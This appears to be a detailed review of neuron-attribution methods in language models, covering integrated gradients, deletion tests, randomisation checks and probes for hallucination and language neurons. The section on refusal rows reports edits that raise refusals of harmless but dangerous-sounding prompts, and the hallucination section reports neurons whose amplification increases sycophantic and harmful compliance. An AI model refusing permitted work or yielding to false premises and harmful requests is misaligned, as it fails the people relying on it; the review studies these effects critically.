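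Both $f$ and $g$ equal 0 at the baseline of 0 and 1 at an input of 1. With one variable, IG equals the total change in output, so it gives the input a score of 1 for both functions. However, the slope at 1 is +1 for $f$ and −1 for $g$, and raising the input to 1.1 raises $f$ to 1.1 and lowers $g$ to 0.88. The plain gradient distinguishes the two functions, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it always detects whether a model is sensitive to small enough changes.

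The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show how often IG fails in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues studied this using simple polynomials of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn at random. For a suitable baseline, any method that meets the first premise gives a score with the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. IG and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

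*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a different impossibility result, for much simpler functions. A single group of correlated inputs makes it impossible to score individual inputs accurately, but scoring groups of inputs can work. If the same holds inside a model, neurons that act together may need a joint score.

### Neurons as inputs to the rest of the model

We can apply the theorem to neurons by treating the activations in one layer as the inputs and everything after that layer as the model. This doesn't work directly for neurons in several layers, because changing an early neuron also changes later ones. Arora and colleagues solve this by treating the mask weights as the inputs, which are all 0 in the contrasting run and all 1 in the normal run.

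More importantly, a researcher who ablates or patches a neuron wants to know what happens at the baseline rather than near the current activation, so the theorem's second premise fails. In the example, setting the input to 0 lowers both $f$ and $g$ by 1, and IG gives the correct value for both. IG can still give the wrong value for an ablation when neurons interact, as in the $\min(1, a+b)$ example, but the theorem does not apply to that problem.

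The theorem does, however, apply to steering a neuron. Doubling the input raises $f$ from 1 to 2 but lowers $g$ from 1 to −2. A positive IG score therefore does not guarantee that amplifying a neuron will strengthen the behaviour, even if removing the neuron weakens it. Doubling still worked on average for the knowledge neurons in BERT.

The theorem rules out a guarantee for every possible model, and for questions about small changes, but a ranking can still be useful in a particular trained model where researchers can check the results. On the benchmark, IG's ranking of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B has a compactness of 0.60, compared with 0.02 for a random ranking, so its scores carry a lot of information about which neurons to keep.

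Bilodeau and colleagues also suggest checking by brute force. For models whose output cannot change too abruptly, they calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect sensitivity to ten inputs more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so this is feasible for a short list of neurons but not for all combinations of thousands.

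### Training on the question itself

Arora and colleagues give two reasons why the theorem does not apply to MAttr. The first is that MAttr is not linear and does not have to satisfy the sum-to-total property. Adding 10 to every score leaves the ranking and all the masks unchanged, so the sum of the scores has no meaning. This is true, but it is little evidence that MAttr is reliable, because the theorem does not apply to a random ranking either, for the same reason.

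Their second reason is better. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that users should define their question precisely and look for a method that directly optimises for it. MAttr directly optimises the choice of which components to keep. Its training includes interactions between components that a fixed formula can miss, and the evaluators can test the resulting circuits on new prompts. But gradient descent may still settle on a poor ranking, as the failure with Adam's default setting shows, and training gives no upper bound on the effect of the neurons it missed.

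MAttr learns one ranking for a whole dataset, so it can't show which neurons mattered for a particular prompt. Arora and colleagues propose training a second network to predict scores for individual prompts, but have not yet built one. MAttr also generally needs new prompt pairs and a new training run for each new task, unless the old ranking transfers. By contrast, IG can score a single new prompt with a few backward passes.

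Even on one task, the researcher has to choose what to train MAttr for. In most of their experiments, Arora and colleagues trained it to preserve the right answer while patching the low-ranked components. They also tried patching the high-ranked components and training for the contrasting answer. On heads and MLP blocks, each version did better on the test that matched its training. A ranking of which components are enough to preserve a behaviour is therefore not the best guide to which ones to patch to change it.

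## Testing neuron rankings by deleting what they rank

Scores such as compactness test the top of a ranking, because evaluators keep the best components and patch the rest. A model should also be able to do without the components ranked lowest. *Faithfulness to Refusal*, a July 2026 study by Eswar, Seth and colleagues from the company Lexsi Labs, tested both ends. They applied seven rankings to five models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, deleted either the lowest-ranked or the highest-ranked part, and measured the damage.

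### Rows of weight matrices

Eswar and colleagues rank the rows of weight matrices in both attention and MLP blocks. They call each row a neuron, but it is not the same as a hidden unit of an MLP block. Each row produces one number in the matrix's output, so zeroing the row fixes that number at zero. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,376,256 such rows.

Two thirds of the rows are the gate and input weights of MLP neurons. A gated neuron multiplies two numbers, one computed from each row, so zeroing either row switches the neuron off, and every neuron appears in the ranking twice. Each row of the down projection instead combines all 14,336 neurons in the layer into one entry of the block's output. About a quarter of the rows belong to attention. Because the ranking includes down projection and attention rows, the results apply only partly to neurons.

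The seven rankings were:

- random order;
- magnitude, the average size of a row's weights;
- Wanda, which multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input and adds up the products along the row;
- mean activation, the average size of the row's output;
- integrated gradients (IG), with 16 steps from a baseline of zero;
- layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the older method from which RelP takes its rules for passing credit backwards;
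- a combination that averages each row's rank under IG and LRP.

The rankings that need data used 128 short passages from Wikipedia. Eswar and colleagues pooled all the rows of a model into one list, zeroed a share of them without any retraining, and measured perplexity on other Wikipedia text. They also averaged the model's accuracy over eight standard tasks. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B with 30% of the rows removed:

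| Ranking | Perplexity, lowest-ranked removed | Perplexity, highest-ranked removed | Task accuracy, lowest-ranked removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged model | 10.6 | 10.6 | 67.1% |
| Combination | 66 | 1.5 million | 39.2% |
| IG | 97.8 | 1.4 million | 38.3% |
| LRP | 830 | 8.3 million | 29.2% |
| Mean activation | 139,874 | 930,749 | 29.9% |
| Wanda | 360,083 | 976,078 | 28.5% |
| Random | 762,286 | 645,432 | 31.6% |
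| Magnitude | 1.05 million | 2.0 million | 30.8% |

The rows that IG ranks lowest matter less than the others, but removing them still badly damaged the model. Perplexity rose ninefold, and accuracy at predicting the missing last word of a passage fell from 77% to 6%. Removing rows by LRP's ranking gave far lower perplexity than using a random ranking, but slightly lower accuracy on the task. Smaller cuts did less damage. When only the 10% of rows that IG ranked lowest were removed, the model had a perplexity of 18.3 and an accuracy of 58.4%.

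The largest perplexities in the table are of little use for comparing rankings. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of about 128,000. Any higher perplexity is worse than blind guessing. At 30%, removing the highest-ranked rows wrecked the model under every ranking, so that column gives almost no evidence about which ranking is best.

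Eswar and colleagues nevertheless use the difference between the two perplexities as their main score. LRP has the best score by a wide margin, although removing IG's lowest-ranked rows did much less damage. Wanda's difference of 616,000 looks like a success.

Chance also strongly affects the results. Removing the bottom 5% of rows in a random ranking should do as much damage as removing the top 5%, but perplexity was 5,647 for the bottom and 101 for the top, even when averaged over three random draws. A few rows may be so important that the result depends on whether one of them is removed.

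On all five models, removing the lowest-ranked 30% left perplexity lower with the three attribution rankings than with the other four. This did not hold at every cut. On Gemma 3 12B, removing the rows that Wanda and mean activation ranked in the lowest 10% did not change perplexity, presumably because those rows were inactive on this kind of text. Removing IG's lowest 10% tripled perplexity, from 19 to 57.

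### Which layer and which row

A ranking can do well by selecting rows from layers where deletion does little damage, even if it selects badly within each layer. To test for this, Eswar and colleagues deleted random rows, but kept the number deleted from each layer the same as under the LRP ranking. On Llama 3.1 8B the perplexity was 459, better than the 830 from deleting the rows selected by LRP. The result on Qwen3 8B was similar, at 649 against 724. LRP's advantage over a random ranking therefore came from how many rows it selected in each layer, and within layers it did no better than chance.

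IG chose rows well within layers. Picking rows at random, with the same number per layer as IG, gave a perplexity of 1,301 on Llama and 3,239 on Qwen, about 13 and 14 times IG's own figures. Still, most of the improvement in Llama's perplexity from 762,286 to 97.8 came from the choice of layers.

Agreement between the two methods was a better guide to which rows could be removed than either method alone. Removing only the rows that both IG and LRP placed in the lowest 30% left Llama almost undamaged, with a perplexity of 10.7. Judging by the overlap between the two lists, this removed about a fifth of all rows. The smaller number of rows does not explain the result, because removing the lowest fifth under the combined ranking gave a perplexity of 30.

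### A repeatable ranking can still be wrong

Deletion tests on a large model take hours. A faster check is whether a ranking stays the same on different data. Eswar and colleagues computed each ranking from 8 passages and again from 128, then correlated the two. They also compared rankings from Wikipedia with rankings from general web text.

| Ranking | Correlation, 8 and 128 passages | Correlation, Wikipedia and web text | Perplexity, lowest 30% removed |
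|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 0.993 | 139,874 |
| IG | 0.965 | 0.970 | 97.8 |
| Combination | 0.945 | 0.950 | 66 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 0.923 | 830 |

Wanda's ranking was almost perfectly repeatable but still failed the deletion test. Including the 8 passages in the 128 raises the first correlation somewhat, but the second comparison used separate texts and gave the same figure.

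The formula explains why. Wanda's score for row $i$ is

$$s_i = \sum_j |W_{ij}|\,\mathrm{RMS}(X_j),$$

where $W_{ij}$ are the row's weights and $\mathrm{RMS}(X_j)$ is the typical size of input $j$. The weights are the same whatever the text, and averaging over many tokens leaves the typical input sizes nearly the same too. Magnitude uses no text at all, so it is perfectly repeatable, and it did even worse. Repeatability shows that sampling noise is small, but a score can measure the wrong thing very precisely. The same caution applies to a probe that keeps selecting the same neurons.

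High repeatability isn't necessary either. LRP's lowest-ranked 30% from Wikipedia and from web text had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.65, yet removing either set gave similar perplexities (830 and 732). Two different lists can be equally good when many rows are dispensable. But Eswar and colleagues overstate the case by calling the most stable ranking the least faithful. IG was more stable than LRP and did much better, although Magnitude was more stable than Wanda and did worse on Llama.

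### What the failure means for Wanda

The test put Wanda at a disadvantage because Wanda was not designed to rank rows. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* as a way to remove single weights. They found it crucial to compare each weight only with others in the same row, so that every row loses the same share. Removing half the weights of LLaMA-7B this way lowered average task accuracy from 60.0% to 54.2%. Eswar and colleagues had to add up the scores along each row and compare rows across the whole model, which is the kind of comparison that Sun and colleagues avoided.

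*Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2023) used another adaptation of Wanda, which removes whole structures instead of single weights, and it did far less damage. At 30% removal, LLaMA-7B's perplexity rose from 12.6 to 38.9. The models and the removed units differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but pooling rows from every layer may explain much of the collapse in the audit. Testing a version that removes a fixed number of rows from each layer would help settle this. The lesson about repeatability holds either way, because the audit's adapted ranking was repeatable and still failed.

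### Randomisation tests

An easier check than deletion is to change something that should affect the scores and see whether they change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* for methods that highlight the pixels behind an image classifier's decision. In one test they replaced the model's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. In the other they trained a model on shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise them. If a method explains what a model has learned, its results should change in both tests.

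Plain gradients passed the test of replacing the model's weights. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed because it produced almost the same picture after every weight had been replaced. Its pictures looked convincing because they outlined the object in the photograph, but they resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no model.

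With random weights, IG's scores still showed the outline of a bird, and their absolute values still correlated with the originals. But when the signs were included, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. IG multiplies an average gradient by the input, so bright pixels can score highly whatever the model has learned. Neuron scores have the same form, with the activation in place of the pixel, so a ranking by absolute score could favour neurons just because they are very active.

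For a language model, the equivalent of shuffling labels is changing which next token counts as correct. Wanda, magnitude and mean activation would give exactly the same rankings after this change, because none of them uses the model's answer. They therefore cannot distinguish the neurons for one answer from those for another, though they might still find rows that are useful in general.

However, failing a randomisation test isn't conclusive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task and the data. When images contained several objects but only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object and passed the test.

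### Rows that make a model refuse

Eswar and colleagues also tested whether attribution can find rows connected to the refusal of harmful requests. They used pairs of harmful and harmless prompts to choose rows in four chat models, while avoiding rows that mattered for language in general. Then they zeroed the chosen rows and tested the models on new prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, this raised refusals of harmful legal requests from about 2% to about 50%.

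As a control for LRP on this model, they also zeroed random rows, using the same number in each layer as LRP had chosen. The table gives the share of harmful prompts refused, with the control averaged over three random draws.

| Type of request | Rows zeroed | LRP's rows | Matched random rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81.4% | 27.4% |
| Crime | 2% | 92.6% | 26.4% |
| Adult content | 1% | 49.8% | 4.3% |
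| Medical | 10% | 76.8% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 10% | 56.0% | 0.5% |

The choice of rows within each layer clearly mattered here, unlike in LRP's general ranking. The edit also involved no training, so it could not add new information the way optimised edits did when they made random attention heads work in Wang and Veitch's experiments.

The first three comparisons are more informative than the last two, although the gap is largest for medical requests. LRP's rows were chosen under the constraint of sparing general language ability, which did not apply to the random rows. A model that loses 10% of its rows at random may no longer write coherent text, and so may be unable to write a refusal. A stricter control would draw random rows from those that are as unimportant for language as LRP's.

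Eswar and colleagues tried 36 combinations of row count and language-protection strength and kept the one with the most refusals, within limits on side effects. This inflates the results, but neighbouring settings usually scored within 10 to 20 percentage points of the chosen one, and the gaps in the table are much larger.

The selected rows also affect general caution and arithmetic, not only refusal of harmful requests. After the edits for hate and crime, the model refused at most 8% of the matched harmless prompts. But on a harder set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, refusals rose from about 30% to between 57% and 88% across the attribution-based edits. The edits for hate and crime also lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 22 to 34 points, from 51%.

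### Sufficient but not unique

LRP and IG both produced refusals, but with largely different rows. The Jaccard overlap between their top 1% was 3% to 6% in every model and category, compared with about 0.5% for random lists. Each list therefore shared about 6% to 11% of its rows with the other. IG did better in nine of ten comparisons on the two smallest models, and each method did better in five of ten on the two larger ones.

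If refusal had a single location, two methods that both found it should have returned mostly the same rows. Eswar and colleagues conclude that many sets of rows can each produce the behaviour, but they do not claim that any one set is necessary. They did not test whether the few rows shared by both lists account for most of the effect. Zeroing only the rows unique to each list would test this.

"Sufficient" also has a different meaning here than in work on circuits, because deleting the set, rather than keeping it, is enough to produce the behaviour. The edited model refuses without the deleted rows, so those rows cannot be where it computes or stores its refusals. The experiment identifies places where an intervention changes refusal but does not establish where refusal comes from.

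### Deletion and unfamiliar states

Deleting part of a model can do damage because the model needs that part, or because the deletion puts the rest of the model into a state that never occurred in training. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large the second effect can be for images. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, and an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new classifier trained on photographs damaged this way reached 63.5%, so most of the useful information was still there.

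Their method, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), applies this to attribution. Researchers delete the highest-scoring pixels from every training and test image, train a new model from scratch, and measure how far accuracy falls. Plain gradients and IG both appeared to work without retraining, but neither did better than deleting random pixels once the model was retrained. Two methods that combine scores from many noisy copies of an image did much better than random.

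ROAR also has limits. If two pixels carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until both are removed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also found that ROAR is biased towards blurry attributions. A more basic problem is that the retrained model may rely on pixels the original ignored, so ROAR measures what information remains available rather than what the original model used. Retraining a language model after deleting neurons would raise the same problem, because the remaining neurons could learn to do what the deleted ones did.

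Eswar and colleagues do not retrain, and they give four reasons why unfamiliar states do not explain their results:

- Both ends of a ranking undergo the same kind of deletion, so any general shock should cancel when they subtract one perplexity from the other.
- A random ranking shows no consistent advantage for its lowest-ranked rows.
- Matched random rows do not produce the refusals.
- The edited models keep most of their fluency and still answer ordinary harmless prompts.

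The first reason is weak because the shock may not be equal. Deleting rows with large outputs may disturb later layers more than deleting rows with small outputs, whatever information they carry. The second reason shows that deletion alone does not favour the bottom of a ranking, but random deletion still destroyed the model. Matched controls are stronger evidence, except in the medical and legal cases.

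The objection hardly matters for the rows that IG ranked lowest. An unfamiliar state would normally add damage, so the low perplexity is good evidence that the model depends less on those rows than on random ones. The objection matters much more for the claim that the highest-ranked rows are important, because removing them could do harm either because the model depends on them or because their removal puts it in an unfamiliar state.

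Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate the two kinds of damage by replacing a component's output with whichever constant does the least harm, found by gradient descent. A constant carries no information about the prompt, so any extra damage from zero ablation must come from the zero itself. On the naming task in GPT-2 small, the least harmful constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero for the median component, and 33% as much as the component's average output. These components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, so the percentages for single rows could differ. The audit could easily be tested in a similar way, by replacing each deleted row's output with its average or a fitted constant and checking whether the rankings keep their order.

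Unfamiliar states are hard to avoid altogether. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose two activations, each measured from its average, always form a point within a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both normal. Combining the first activation of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle. The researchers prove that such combinations can fall outside almost any shape other than a box aligned with the axes.

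Activations outside the normal range are harmless if later layers ignore the difference. But they can also trigger a pathway that the model does not normally use, and the behaviour may then look just as the researcher expected. Grant and colleagues therefore argue that the harm depends on what the researcher is claiming. An unusual pathway may be acceptable to someone who only wants a model that refuses more often. But fluent text from the edited model is not enough to show how the original model refuses, which would require comparing the two models' internal activations during a refusal.

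## Hallucination neurons and five tests of their location

An attribution score is calculated for one input. To claim that a neuron belongs to a concept, such as hatred, or a tendency, such as making things up, researchers have to combine many inputs. They can average the examples and then score the neurons once, or score the neurons on every example and train a probe to find those associated with the concept or tendency.

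### One vector for a whole concept

In *NEAT*, Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025) ran 2,000 hateful Wikipedia comments through GPT-2 Large, averaged the last layer's vectors over all tokens and comments, and fed the result back into the model as if it were a token's embedding. Then they zeroed one neuron at a time and summed the absolute changes in the log-probabilities of a list of hateful words. Because the comments are averaged first, this takes one pass per neuron instead of one per neuron for each comment. But a neuron that suppresses hateful words can score as high as one that promotes them, and the model never receives an averaged vector like this in normal use.

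Zeroing the top ten neurons lowered the average probability of the last token in ten hateful comments to about 5 in a million. Guessing at random among GPT-2's 50,000 or so tokens would give about 20 in a million. Because the model did worse than random guessing, it probably lost more than its ability to continue hateful text, but the comparison did not include harmless sentences or random neurons.

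The results on gender are more convincing. The model had to guess from a short biography whether its subject was a man or a woman. Removing 11 neurons linked to male stereotypes cut accuracy on men from 98.4% to 5.0%, while accuracy on women rose from 95.1% to 99.2%. Removing 11 neurons linked to female stereotypes cut accuracy on women to 2.9% and left accuracy on men above 96%. General damage to the model would not produce this pattern. However, Kavuri and colleagues selected the neurons by their effect on words like "he" and "she", so the neurons may control the choice of gendered words without encoding any stereotype.

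### Contribution scores and a sparse probe

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, used a probe to look for neurons associated with hallucination, in which a model states something plausible but false. They sampled ten answers to each of many trivia questions. For each of six models, they kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They then measured each neuron's contribution with a score called CETT:

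$$\mathrm{CETT}_j = \frac{\lVert n_j\,w_j\rVert}{\lVert \sum_k n_k\,w_k\rVert},$$

where $n_j$ is the neuron's activation, $w_j$ is its output vector, and the denominator is the length of the whole MLP block's output. If the activation is 2, the output vector has length 0.5 and the block's output has length 20, CETT is 0.05. Gao and colleagues averaged the score over the tokens that contained the answer and, separately, over the rest of the response.

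CETT measures only size. It ignores the direction of the output vector, so it does not depend on which answer the neuron favours. Apart from the denominator, it is the same as the Activations score, which did worst at deleting memorised passages in the tests by Chang and colleagues. Any link to hallucination has to come from the probe, which Gao and colleagues trained by minimising

$$-\sum_i \log \Pr(y_i \mid x_i) + \lambda \sum_j |\theta_j| .$$

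Here $x_i$ is a list of CETT scores, one per neuron, and $\theta_j$ is the weight the probe gives to neuron $j$. The label $y_i$ is 1 for the answer tokens of a false response and 0 for everything else. The second term, called an L1 penalty, drives most weights to exactly zero. Gao and colleagues named the neurons that kept positive weights "H-Neurons".

The hallucination neurons made up between 0.001% and 0.035% of all neurons, with roughly 9 in Llama 3.1 8B and 160 in Mistral 7B. On new trivia questions, probes trained on these neurons classified 70% to 84% of responses correctly, compared with 56% to 68% for probes trained on the same number of random neurons. On biomedical questions, their accuracy was 66% to 76%. Accuracy varied more on questions about things that do not exist, such as an invented medicine. It was 97% for Llama 3.3 70B but 43% for Llama 3.1 8B, where the random-neuron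 probes did better.

The probes also detected false answers in the base models, before any instruction training. This suggests that the signal arises during pretraining.

### From hallucination to over-compliance

To test whether the models use these neurons, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. They measured how often each model accepted a false premise, followed misleading text in the prompt, dropped a correct answer when the user objected, or obeyed a harmful request. All four behaviors generally became more common as the factor rose, though unevenly in some models. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons promote "over-compliance", and that hallucination is one form of it.

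They compared the neurons with random ones for detection but not for this intervention, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the model in general. Tripling the activations of random neurons might also make the model worse at noticing false premises.

The experiment also did not measure whether suppressing the neurons reduces hallucination on ordinary questions. The selection procedure made a large change in accuracy less likely, because Gao and colleagues chose the penalty strength partly to keep performance on trivia questions high when they suppressed the neurons.

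### Why a sparse probe can choose arbitrarily

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B, which have 348,160 neurons each. The paper proposed five tests for any claim that a sparse probe has located a behaviour. Three of the tests depend on how the L1 penalty treats neurons that carry the same information.

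Suppose two neurons always have identical CETT scores, and the probe needs a total weight of 2 on them. The L1 penalty is the same whether all the weight is on one neuron ($|2| + |0| = 2$) or split evenly ($|1| + |1| = 2$). In real data the scores differ slightly, so a small advantage in the training sample can determine which neuron the probe keeps. An L2 penalty, which adds up squared weights, would be 4 for the uneven solution and 2 for the even one, so a probe trained with it would keep both neurons.

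These are the results for Gemma 3 4B on general trivia questions (TriviaQA), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and questions typed into a search engine (NQ-Open).

| | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons selected | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Detection (AUROC) | 0.820 | 0.974 | 0.628 |
| Selected neurons with a close correlate | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Average Jaccard overlap across resamples | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
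| Selected neurons also chosen by the L2 probe | 10% | 25% | 0% |

AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random false answer higher than a random correct one, so guessing gives 0.5. Detection clearly replicated, though only weakly on NQ-Open. Cavus and colleagues say their results exceed the original ones, but they compare gains in AUROC with gains in accuracy. In a similar run on TriviaQA, the probe's balanced accuracy was 71%, while Gao and colleagues reported 77% accuracy for the same model.

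**Correlated neighbours.** This test checks whether the probe picked one neuron from a correlated group and ignored the others. For each selected neuron, Cavus and colleagues looked for an unselected one whose scores had a correlation with it above 0.7 or below -0.7. They found one for 19 of the 22, though the 22 include only 17 different neurons because some appear in more than one list. A correlation of 0.7 means one neuron accounts for only about half the variance in the other, so these neighbours are not necessarily interchangeable. Knowing how many randomly chosen neurons have such a neighbour would also help.

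**Resampling.** A list may depend on which questions were in the training data. Cavus and colleagues drew five new training sets at random from the original one, with repeats allowed, and trained a probe on each. The average overlaps were 0.45 to 0.69, which for lists of equal length means that two lists shared roughly 62% to 82% of their neurons. The lists were therefore moderately stable, with overlaps far above chance. The proposed pass mark of 0.7 is harsh for short lists, because two lists of four that differ in a single neuron have an overlap of only 0.6.

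One test compares the neurons selected by an L1 probe with those selected by an L2 probe. If they differ, the list depends on the choice of penalty as well as on the model. Here the two lists shared at most a quarter of their neurons. This partly repeats the finding about correlated neighbours, because an L2 probe spreads its weight over a group of correlated neurons and so lowers the rank of each one. The low overlap therefore shows that the list is not unique, but the neurons on it may still be informative.

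### The control for the causal result

The fourth test is a matched random control, which shows how much accuracy changes when researchers disturb random neurons in the same layers. Cavus and colleagues used 500 questions per condition and five random seeds, and measured the share of correct answers:

| | Normal | Selected neurons at zero | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
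| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.490 | 0.482 |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.467 | 0.504 |

On TriviaQA, suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 0.024, but accuracy under the random control was also 0.014 below normal. More than half of the drop is not specific to the selected neurons, and the remaining 0.010 amounts to five questions in 500. On BioASQ, accuracy under the random control was 0.018 above normal, twice the size of the 0.009 drop from suppressing the selected neurons. Disturbing a few random neurons can evidently change accuracy by about as much as suppressing the selected ones.

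Cavus and colleagues nevertheless report a significant causal effect "beyond random baselines". Their p-values, below 0.001 for TriviaQA and 0.026 for BioASQ, come from McNemar's test, which compares how many answers changed from right to wrong with how many changed from wrong to right when the selected neurons were suppressed. This shows that suppression changes the answers, but not that these neurons matter more than others. To show that, they would have to compare suppressing the selected neurons with suppressing random ones on the same questions, and repeat the comparison with many random sets.

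The p-values may also be too small. A change of 0.009 is only four or five questions in 500, so the test presumably pooled the five seeds. If the seeds reused the same questions, the pooled answers are not independent.

The direction of the effect is also odd, because accuracy fell when it should have risen if the suppressed neurons caused hallucination. This may be because Cavus and colleagues kept every neuron with a non-zero weight, including any with negative weights, which are more active when the answer is correct. Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of hallucination. If refusals count as wrong, as they did when Cavus and colleagues labelled the training data, accuracy doesn't rise when a model admits ignorance instead of inventing a wrong answer. Suppressing the neurons may also have damaged the model generally, which Cavus and colleagues acknowledge they did not check.

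### The detector transfers better than the list

If hallucination had one mechanism in a few fixed neurons, probes trained on different questions should find the same neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, the neuron lists for TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, far more than chance would produce. TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. Three neurons from the TriviaQA list also appeared in MedGemma's list for BioASQ, but MedGemma comes from the same model family, so this is weak evidence that different models have the same mechanism.

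Cavus and colleagues measured significance against lists drawn at random from all 348,160 neurons. This standard is easy to beat, because some neurons may be useful to a probe for almost any label. Running the same search for an unrelated property, such as whether a question is about sport, would show how much overlap comes from the method itself.

A probe can work on new questions even when a search on those questions would select different neurons. The NQ-Open probe had an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ, although the neurons selected on the two datasets did not overlap. Information about hallucination therefore seems readable from many different sets of neurons. Cavus and colleagues similarly conclude that the original method finds a real signal but does not identify a unique location for it.

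### Re-tests with random neurons

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found much less transfer. They tested five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on six domains: trivia, law, finance, science, morality and code. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain but only 0.563 across domains. However, their tasks included judging the sentiment of financial news and spotting vulnerable code, where a wrong answer may have little in common with an invented fact. The result therefore does not contradict the transfer found between sets of factual questions.

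They also suppressed and amplified the neurons in three of the models, with random neurons as a control. Setting the hallucination neurons' activations to zero changed the error rate by 0.0019, which was not significant, and tripling the activations had no larger effect.

In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) directly compared steering selected neurons with steering random ones, which Cavus and colleagues did not do. They tested three medical models and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on medical questions. Steering the selected neurons changed the output by 0.012 on their measure, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The difference was 0.0042, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0002 to 0.0096. Across 16 combinations of model and dataset, no test comparing targeted steering with controls was significant after correction for multiple testing. A small advantage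 for the selected neurons remains possible, because some datasets had too few false answers to detect a small effect and the interventions covered only one layer at a time.

Their detection results help explain why so many lists of neurons work. Selected neurons beat random ones only when the probe used fewer than about 50 neurons. With 300, random sets did as well. On Llama, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.863, and one trained on 500 random neurons from the same layer reached 0.859. Gao and colleagues' random control used only as many neurons as their probe had selected, roughly nine in Llama, so it could not show that larger random sets do as well as selected ones.

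The length of the list also depends heavily on the method. In this study, an L1 probe on a single layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct kept 3,046 neurons. The scoring formula also changes which neurons are listed. Ranking neurons by CETT and by gate output gave top-50 lists with a Jaccard overlap of 0.01 to 0.04, but nearly identical detection performance.

None of these re-tests repeated the four measures of over-compliance. They weaken the claim that a few neurons control whether a model gets facts right, but they don't show whether scaling Gao and colleagues' neurons affects compliance more than scaling random ones would.

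### Languages, skills, safety and repetition

Researchers have named neuron sets for many other traits, and the evidence for some of them is much stronger. LAPE, a common method for finding language-specific neurons, selects those that are active mainly on text in one or a few languages. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Mondal, Sen and colleagues, 2025) compared LAPE with another activation-based method in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo, and the two methods chose largely different neurons. Neither changing the neurons' activations nor fine-tuning them reliably improved performance in languages such as Hindi and Urdu, and fine-tuning random neurons gave similar results. But the fine-tuning also trained the attention layers, which may account for most of the change in performance in both cases.

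A model may use a set of neurons for a skill even if the set cannot improve that skill. In the same study, zeroing Llama's LAPE neurons for Chinese lowered the share of exactly correct answers to Chinese reading questions from 56% to 33%.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) gives a clearer causal result. Its method compares the full range of a neuron's activations in seven languages and selects neurons whose activations in one language, or a small group, differ from those in the rest. The intervention replaces a neuron's activation with its average in the other languages. In Llama 3.1 8B, replacing the English neurons' activations this way made the correct next token in English text about four times less likely on average, while mostly leaving other languages unaffected. Averaged over the seven languages, the damage to the target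 language per neuron was about five times as large as with neurons selected by LAPE. General disturbance would have harmed the other languages too, so this is good evidence that the model uses the selected neurons for particular languages.

Unexpectedly, neurons selected for Chinese alone had almost no effect on Chinese, but those selected for Chinese and Japanese together had a large effect on both.

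In *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024) trained probes for 22 tasks, from grammar to fact-checking, using estimates of how each neuron affects the possible answers. They found that different sets of neurons could represent the same skill, which suggests that skills are represented redundantly.

Probe-based lists can also be stable. *NeST* (2026) reports that its set of "safety neurons" stayed largely the same with different random seeds and a different collection of harmful prompts. The set is therefore less likely to be an accident of sampling, but as the Wanda ranking showed, a repeatable list can still fail when researchers test it by deleting what it ranks.

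In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 4 models that get stuck repeating themselves on tasks such as listing all 88 constellations. They ranked neurons by gradient times activation, but the top 100 neurons for different loops on the same prompt overlapped by only about 10% in one model and 20% in another. They therefore used the rankings only to suggest candidates, and chose the final edits by generating complete answers and counting loops.

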